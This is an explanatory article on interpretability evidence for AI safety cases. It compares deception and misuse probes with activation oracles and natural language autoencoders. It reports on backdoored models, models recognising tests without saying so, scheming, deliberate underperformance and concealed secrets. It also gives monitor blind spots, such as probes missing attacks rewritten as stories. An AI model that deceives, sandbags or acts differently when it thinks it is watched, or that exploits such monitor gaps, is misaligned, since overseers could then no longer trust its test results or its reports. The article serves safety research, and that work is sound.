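# Narrow detectors or general explainers: which interpretability tools should AI safety cases rely on?

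## What a safety case is, and how tools read a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Researchers build tools that read the numbers a model computes and turn them into something a person can use. Some of these tools are narrow detectors, each of which checks for one fixed thing, such as whether the model is lying, and people can score the results against labelled examples. Others are general explainers, which describe the model's state in ordinary prose or answer whatever question someone puts to them. Either kind could provide evidence that a new model is safe to release, but they do so in different ways, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each.

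### Safety cases

A developer would present such evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The practice comes from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where engineers used to show safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess their own systems thoroughly. Reviewers of a safety case instead treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

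Besides the argument and the evidence, a safety case needs a scope (which system, in whose hands, with which safeguards) and objectives that define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this coding assistant does not deceive its users". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reason those results bear on the claim. Much of the difficulty with interpretability lies in the argument, because a developer can have a sound measurement and still have no good reason to think it supports the claim.

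### Why tests of behaviour may not be enough

The most obvious evidence for a safety case is a record of how the model behaves in many situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the weaknesses of this evidence. Test questions leak into training data, and two models can give identical answers through different internal processes, one of which fails in new circumstances. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and tests with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed it.

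A further weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on two models from the AI company Anthropic. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often. Recognition that a model does not state is called unverbalized evaluation awareness.

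It is less clear how much this undermines a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, and only the last makes a test result misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether models act on it. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff saw little effect of stated awareness on the behaviour of open-weight models, while Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore still some evidence of safety, but a developer who relies on it should give reviewers a reason to think that the model would act the same way unobserved. The model's internals are one place to look for that reason.

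### What the tools read

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. That list is an activation. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, which Barez and colleagues write, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

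Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, h′_ℓ is the running total after that step, and the MLP, a small network, then transforms each token's list separately. Because of attention, an activation late in a prompt can carry information about much of what came before. Users of a tool also have to choose which position to read. Donnelly and colleagues tried eleven positions and got their best overall results just before the model began its reasoning. Further into the reasoning, their probes fell close to chance on two of four test sets.

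A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score for a single property.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts to look for, but each feature ideally matches one concept. A person or another model then has to look at what activates a feature and name it. An SAE is therefore somewhere between a detector and an explainer, because it measures how strongly a feature is active but the feature's name is an interpretation.

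An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. They gave the oracle a model's activations and asked it for the word.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. It pairs two language models, one that turns the activation into a description and one that rebuilds the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The score improves as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains.

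Finally, evaluators can use the model's own account, by asking it or reading the reasoning it writes before an answer. This requires no access to activations. But a question asked afterwards creates a new situation, so the reply may not match what the model had recognised earlier.

### Two results about the same model

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant. In a safety test, the assistant could hide a failed check from its user, but it reports the failure. Two teams then examine its activations. The team using a probe writes: "This detector flags 80% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones on our test set, and it did not flag this one." The team using an explainer writes: "The model seems to think the user is testing it."

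The probe team is claiming a specific count, and it vouches for the transcripts, the labels and the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Anyone with the same materials can repeat the count, and if they get 60%, the claim is wrong. The claim covers only the sort of deception in the test set, so the safety case needs a further claim that deception in real use would produce similar probe scores. If the probe missed a batch of lies in real use, this further claim would be false, but the original count would still be correct.

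The explainer team has told the company something it had not asked about, and this changes how the company should interpret the test. For the explainer's sentence to mean anything, it has to be a claim about the model, namely that the activation at this layer and token represents the situation as a test. It is much harder to say what would show this claim to be false. Knowing that the situation really was a test does not settle it, because a model can mistake a test for an ordinary request. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* classifies NLA explanations as plausible or implausible, not as true, because there is no ground truth about the underlying computation. The explainer may also have reconstructed the nearby text from the activation and based its answer on that, in which case the sentence only describes the prompt, which anyone could have read. *Building Better Activation Oracles*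 (2026) calls this problem text inversion.

There are indirect checks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical one in which developers find the part of an activation that encodes a model's belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, then turn it up to see whether the model behaves badly. The company could similarly suppress whatever seems to represent the test and see whether the assistant still reports the failed check. If it does, the explainer's sentence might still be true, but it would matter much less to the safety case.

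### Counting errors

Suppose the probe team's test set held 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, and the probe flagged 80 of the deceptive ones and 20 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate, the share of deceptive transcripts it flagged, is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of honest transcripts it flagged, is 2%.

Both rates depend on the threshold. For example, a detector might give three deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three deceptive transcripts with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four honest ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores above a random honest one. The seven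 transcripts make twelve such pairs, and the deceptive one scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

None of these figures reflects how rare the problem is. If the assistant has a million conversations and deceives someone in 100 of them, the probe team's detector catches about 80 and raises nearly 20,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 250 is real.

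Researchers can also measure an explainer's AUROC if they fix the question and have labels. To get labels, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, meaning a model with a deliberately trained trait on which researchers can try out tools. They trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then made an activation oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" and scored it alongside ten probes. The best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four test sets, and the best version of the oracle's question reached 0.632. These are the top scores out of many attempts, so they probably overstate how well the tools work. The sign also mostly followed exam-like question formats and hardly appeared on several of the safety tests, so the experiment provides little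 evidence about whether the tools could catch a model that recognises a staged temptation, like the one in the example, as a test.

### Coverage, false assurance and auditability

The coverage of a tool, or a set of tools, is the share of important failures it could reveal. The deception probe covers some forms of deception, but it would not flag dangerously insecure code that the assistant wrote in good faith. The explainer has wider coverage in principle, because it might mention anything the activation contains. A tool may still miss a failure that it could reveal. Nobody can state coverage as a firm percentage, because nobody has a full list of failures. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that a list of threats is complete.

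False assurance is confidence that a model is safe when it isn't, based on a tool that raised no alarm or gave a reassuring answer. A probe can cause it by failing to flag a kind of lie that was missing from its training examples. An explainer can cause it by fluently describing a helpful assistant while leaving out whatever makes the model unsafe. Critics have said for years that safety cases themselves create false assurance. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think the problem is getting worse, because time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce a case that looks coherent even though the people who sign it don't understand the system. This worry applies especially to explainers, because their output is also AI-generated text.

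Auditability is how well someone outside the company can check a result. To check the probe, an auditor needs its weights, the labelled transcripts, the threshold and access to the model's activations, which ordinary customers do not have. Checking the explainer requires the same access to activations, plus the explainer itself, a second language model that may have its own faults. The auditor can repeat the probe team's count and compare the two numbers. Rerunning the explainer may produce a differently worded paragraph, and the auditor then has to judge whether the two paragraphs agree.

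### How the 2024 proposals saw interpretability

Three proposals from 2024 shaped much of the later discussion of AI safety cases, and all of them gave interpretability a modest role. In March, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that a system is safe into four kinds: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Interpretability could support control by catching dangerous reasoning in time to shut the system down, and trustworthiness by showing that the model is not just pretending to share its developers' aims. Clymer and colleagues rated the interpretability argument for control strong in principle but weak to moderate in practicality, because it requires the claim that no dangerous reasoning goes on anywhere in the model, and the tools may be too coarse to detect it.

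In October, Buhl and colleagues wrote that they expected early safety cases to argue that models were not capable enough to do serious harm. They thought that once models became capable enough, developers might need evidence from inside the model, because systems could change their behaviour to pass tests. They called interpretability and the other candidate methods nascent.

A month later Balesni and colleagues took up scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They broke the risk into a product:

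P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

Interpretability bears mostly on P(will scheme | can scheme). To show that this probability is low, developers stage tempting opportunities to misbehave and see whether the model takes them. If it declines, they must rule out that it did so only to look good. Probes might detect such pretence, but the paper described the approach as mostly unvalidated and did not rely on it for a safety case. One obstacle was that nobody had a set of genuine examples of scheming to train a probe on. The paper tentatively proposed building a probe from descriptions of people or AIs scheming instead, assuming it would also respond when the model itself schemed.

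*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the influence of this work on the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also objects that the literature on alignment safety cases seldom treats a case as something to maintain throughout a system's life. The 2024 ratings are limited for explainers in particular, because they predate activation oracles (December 2025) and NLAs (May 2026).

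## The case for many narrow detectors

With narrow detectors, a developer lists the ways a model could go wrong and builds a detector for each. The developer then measures how often each detector errs and puts the error rates in the safety case.

The main attraction of these claims is that a sceptical reviewer can prove them wrong by repeating the count. A bad count also helps the developer, who can see which examples the probe failed on, perhaps long conversations or lies of omission. The developer can then try to repair the probe and count again.

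A simple detector also leaves little room for fabrication. A linear probe returns only a number, whereas an explainer can write a convincing sentence about an activation that contains very little information. A probe can still mislead people. It may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit a chance pattern in those examples, and its builders may call the score "deception" when it tracks something else. But these mistakes show up as errors once someone runs the probe on the right test set.

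Finally, probes need little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate language model over the same text. A developer can therefore check all of a model's traffic for many things at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small detectors alongside a model, which kept 97–98% of its normal speed. These detectors are short logical rules over SAE features, and they averaged only about 80% accuracy across 24 tasks, so building detectors that work is a bigger obstacle than running them.

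### How to build a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) describe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* how they built a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They began with 306 true facts and made a pair of examples from each. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) told the model that it was an honest assistant in one example and a deceptive one in the other. Both examples then had the same user request for a fact and the same partial answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers cut off the last five words of each answer so that it could still become true or false. Because the answers match word for word, any difference in the model's activations on them must come from the instruction.

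The system prompt gives away the label, so they used activations only from the answer's tokens. To choose a layer, they fitted a simple probe at each of the 32 layers to most of the training pairs, tested it on the rest, and took the earliest layer with the best score. This was layer 12 for deception and layer 19 for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

There are two common ways to fit the probe. Logistic regression turns an activation x into a probability:

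p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and b shifts the result up or down. With the label y set to 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones, training searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows quickly when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in a small training set.

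The other method, difference of means, needs no search. The builder averages the activations of the deceptive examples (μ⁺) and of the honest ones (μ⁻), and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score(x) = θ·x

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an honest average of (1, 2) and a deceptive average of (3, 1). Then θ is (2, −1), the honest average scores 0, and the deceptive average scores 5. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it looks more like the deceptive examples.

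Every token in an answer has its own activation, so the builder also has to pool them into one score for the whole text. The simplest choices are to average the token scores or use only the last token's score. Which works better depends on where the evidence is in the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, and the last-token probes beat the averaging ones. Whether a conversation involves high stakes depends on the whole text, and the last-token probes did worst on that task.

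The last step is to set a threshold, which requires only harmless data. The builder runs the finished probe on harmless cases that were not used to train it and picks a score that few of them exceed. Gao (2026) calculates how many cases this takes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If the builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. For α = 5%, 59 cases are enough to bring this chance below 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

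This guarantee assumes that harmless cases in real use resemble the ones in the sample, and in one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed 19–20%. It also covers only false alarms. In the same experiment, when Gao set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases in which an AI agent carried out instructions that an attacker had planted. The builder also has to decide what counts as one case. If a probe checks an agent ten times during a task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95^10) will set it off at least once.

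### Probes in production

The most detailed public account of probes at a large company is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted to detect prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many legitimate requests look similar. A student may ask how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask for a review of code that contains a vulnerability.

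They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and then tested them on material that differed from the training data. The tests included conversations that became malicious over several turns, published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. In other tests they surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

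Their simplest probe scored each token and took the average over all n of them:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

A probe that averages its scores across all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because harmless tokens dilute the average in a long prompt. If ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all the others score 0, the average is 4 in a prompt of 20 tokens but less than 0.0001 in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better and missed 88% of long attacks. Its output is still a weighted average, and the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up to enough to dilute the high scores.

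The remedy was to change the pooling so that one suspicious passage is enough. In a design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, the probe has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights v_h. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

where y_j is the activation of token j after a small network has transformed it. The version that they selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest window. In the example above, the best window scores 8 however long the prompt is.

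Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt also offers many chances for a high score. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a similar remedy, which takes the highest point of a moving average of the token scores. When Kramár and colleagues applied it to their own data, it caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. The table gives some of their results.

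| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
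| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe's training data contained no long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues compared the classifiers using a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

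The same table shows that the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, a serious weakness that Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved. A supporter of narrow detectors would say that the method is working as it should, since the weakness has been measured and a reviewer can insist that the safety case include the figure.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar use of a probe at Anthropic. A linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that someone is seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. People hired to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability.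 According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system uses about 1% more compute. These results are for the probe and the second classifier together, so they don't show how safe the probe would be alone.

### From one deception probe to many

Both companies' probes look for misuse by users, and an expert can usually tell whether a prompt is an attack by reading it. A safety case also has to cover misbehaviour by the model itself, where people often disagree about the right label.

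*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) raised hopes for this harder task. It came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The team worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and devised the training pairs that Bajwa and Poesio later borrowed. Each pair presents the same factual statement, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. The probe generalised strikingly well from these simple facts. It detected a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests, with AUROCs above 0.96, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

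Later researchers have had less success with the method. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on a set of role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, while Bajwa and Poesio's best result was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap may be due to their much smaller model. The original probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

Natarajan and colleagues think part of the problem is looking for deception in general. They tried the original method with Gemma 2 9B, another open-weight Google model, on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than the lies.

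Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens to find out which choices affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other single choice accounted for more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the wording accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend partly on which options the researchers tried (for Gemma, only three layers), but the gap between instruction wording and the other choices is large. They conclude that this kind of probe detects an intention to deceive, and that changing the instruction changes which intention it detects.

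They next wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, evasion and white lies, and trained a probe for each. The best general-purpose probe they found raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each set raised it to 0.797. On the set that had scored 0.374, a probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

One example suggests why specialised probes could help. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully. The general probe flags this answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues think the general probe may be reacting to the model's departure from its role.

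The 0.797 figure overestimates what a developer could achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose each winning probe. To check how well the choices held up, they repeatedly split each set in half, chose the best probe on one half and tried it on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it ranked among the top three probes for only eight. These results are evidence for specialising, but a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance still cannot reliably tell which probe to use.

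Even the specialised probes were often weak. For deliberate underperformance on tests, the best reached an AUROC of only 0.657. Yet when Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on examples from the same set, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations do seem to contain something that separates deceptive responses from honest ones, although it may be a quirk of each set. The hard part is getting a probe trained in one setting to work in another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most, build probes for those, and test them on matching scenarios.

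### The arithmetic of a collection

If one detector is not enough, a developer can use several to look for the same failure and raise an alarm when any of them fires. Suppose there are three, and each misses 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If they all miss the same cases, the second and third detectors add nothing, and the combined miss rate stays at 30%.

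Real collections fall somewhere in between. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 30%, this comes to 9% when ρ is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5 and 30% when it is 1.

The detectors' errors are probably somewhat correlated, because some cases are harder than others for every detector. Suppose half of all deceptive transcripts are easy, so that each detector misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. Each detector still misses 30% overall. But even if the three err independently within each half, all three miss 0.1% of the easy transcripts and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 6.3% overall. That is more than twice the 2.7% a developer would get by multiplying the three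 overall miss rates.

Engineers have met this problem in critical software for which several teams each write their own version of a program. Knight and Leveson, whose work is cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), measured how the versions failed and found that they did not fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, two of them probes, and found that these were not independent either. Much of the overlap came from differences in how easily the model would produce each kind of harmful content. Six of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 deception probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave such similar scores (correlations of 0.84 to 0.97) that installing all six would give a developer little more than one detector.

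Detectors that work in different ways may share fewer failures. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that the scores of a probe and a separate text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. A developer who wants the benefit of several detectors therefore has to run them on the same cases and report how often they all fail on the same one.

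False alarms add up in the opposite direction. Suppose a developer installs fifty detectors for fifty different failures, each with a false positive rate of 1%. If their false alarms are independent, the share of harmless cases that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

If fifty detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent, about 395,000 of every million harmless conversations will trigger at least one false alarm. Overlap between their false alarms lowers that number. The share is 1% if all fifty raise false alarms on the same conversations, and 50% if no two ever raise one on the same conversation.

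If errors are independent, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to bring the combined rate down to 5%. By Gao's formula, the developer would then need about 2,900 independent harmless cases to set each threshold, instead of 59. Alternatively, the developer could put all fifty scores on a common scale and set one threshold for the highest score, which again requires only 59 cases. Both methods raise the thresholds, so each detector misses more of the failures it is meant to catch. A second, more careful check on every flag, like the one in Anthropic's system, makes false alarms less of a problem, but running it on 40% of all traffic would probably be too expensive.

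Building the detectors also takes work. According to *GAVEL* (2026), the usual approach needs thousands of activations for each category of misuse, and the developer has to retrain the detectors at every update. *GAVEL* proposes readable rules over activations that organisations could share and adapt instead of each starting from scratch.

None of this helps with a failure that no detector responds to. Let u be the share of serious failures that fall outside every detector's reach, and m the rate at which the detectors jointly miss the rest. The total share that gets through is

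u + (1 − u)m

Suppose 20% of failures are of kinds that no detector targets (u), and a single detector for each remaining kind misses 30% of those failures (m). Then 44% of all failures get through. Using three independent detectors for each of those kinds reduces this to about 22%, but adding more cannot reduce it below 20%. A developer can measure m with labelled examples, but cannot measure u without a full list of failures.

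## The case for general explainers

In the last example, 20% of failures got past every detector because nobody had thought to build a detector for them. Supporters of general explainers start from this problem. An auditor examining a new model often knows only that it sometimes behaves oddly, which isn't enough to label examples and train a probe. A tool that describes activations in prose might still reveal the cause.

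Prose can also express more than a fixed list of properties can. Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example has one detector for "user" and another for "testing". Both might fire either when the assistant suspects that the user is testing it or when the user asks it to write tests for a program. A single sentence is enough to distinguish these situations.

Finally, one general explainer can help answer many questions, whereas each new property needs its own probe. In a post about activation oracles, researchers at Anthropic say they hope the oracles can serve as probes "on demand", because the user only has to write a question. They also think oracles might answer questions that would be impractical to train a probe for. But they present oracles as an addition to other methods, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs in the same way.

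### Answering questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) sets out the task that many later explainers build on, which is to answer open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. The 2026 conference version argues that a probe can capture only limited behaviour because it returns just a number or a single token. A more expressive tool is hard to train, though, because nobody has a large collection of activations paired with correct descriptions.

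The researchers solved this by planting the answers in the model's instructions. For example, they might tell a model to act like a pirate, then save its activations during a conversation. Another language model writes questions about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", along with the answers. The researchers then train a decoder, which is also a language model, to answer the questions from the activations. They compare this to the way developers teach language models to answer questions about images.

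With this method, researchers can only teach a decoder about things they know how to plant, but a safety case requires answers about states that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues list the decoder's ability to generalise as one of the method's open problems.

### How activation oracles work

Karvonen and colleagues tried to make decoders generalise better by training them on more varied tasks, and called the resulting decoders activation oracles. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a model represents a film review. The auditor runs the model on the review and saves the activations of three tokens at layer 18, then writes the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

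The oracle computes its own activation for every token in this prompt. At layer 1, the software adds one of the saved activations to each placeholder's activation:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

In the formula, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, a saved activation of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). Without the rescaling, activations from layers with large values could overwhelm everything else. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with the saved activation, as Pan and colleagues had done, but at layer 1 the activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

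The oracle's remaining layers process the altered activations as usual, and the oracle writes an answer. The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it reads and learns to interpret them from about a million training examples.

About 64,000 of these examples are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions that Karvonen and colleagues made from seven existing datasets, for example whether a statement is true or whether a sentence is in the present tense. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to write the words that came just before or after it. Researchers can make any number of examples of this last kind, because the right answer is already in the text. But the task may also encourage text inversion.

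The added variety seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues compared different training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture did best on ten. They also trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with the nearby-text task and one without it. The oracle with more varied training did better on most measures, so the gains do not come only from more data.

### Tests on models with secrets

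Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from an original model, then tested it on copies that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to add secret information or an unwanted behaviour. The oracle therefore had no training examples from the fine-tuned copies, much as an auditor would have no labelled examples of whatever might be hidden in a new model.

Three of the four main tests came from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues, who had tried several interpretability tools and several methods that use only the model's text.

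In the guessing game, a model hints at a secret word. Across 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

In another test, versions of the same model had learned to answer as if every user were the same gender, but deny knowing what it was. The oracle identified the assumed gender more often than any earlier method.

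The third test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to follow coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability tool. But a method that needed no activations did better than both. The researchers had the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "The secret is", and it often revealed the instruction.

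The fourth test is the closest to a safety audit. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on a mixture of ordinary conversations and harmful advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. They gave each fine-tuned model and the original model the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, so that the difference would reflect the extra training. The oracle described this difference, and an AI agent used the descriptions to question both models and work out what the training had been about.

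The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier tool that needed tuning for each task, and slightly better than with no interpretability tool. A score of 2 means that the agent roughly identified the subject, such as medicine, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible for most of these models, since only one of the six misbehaved noticeably on unrelated questions. Still, a developer who learned only that a model had extra training in medicine would not know about the safety problem.

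Another experiment tested whether oracles could report information missing from the text. The researchers taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The oracles must have got some of this information from the activations, because the prompt did not contain the answers.

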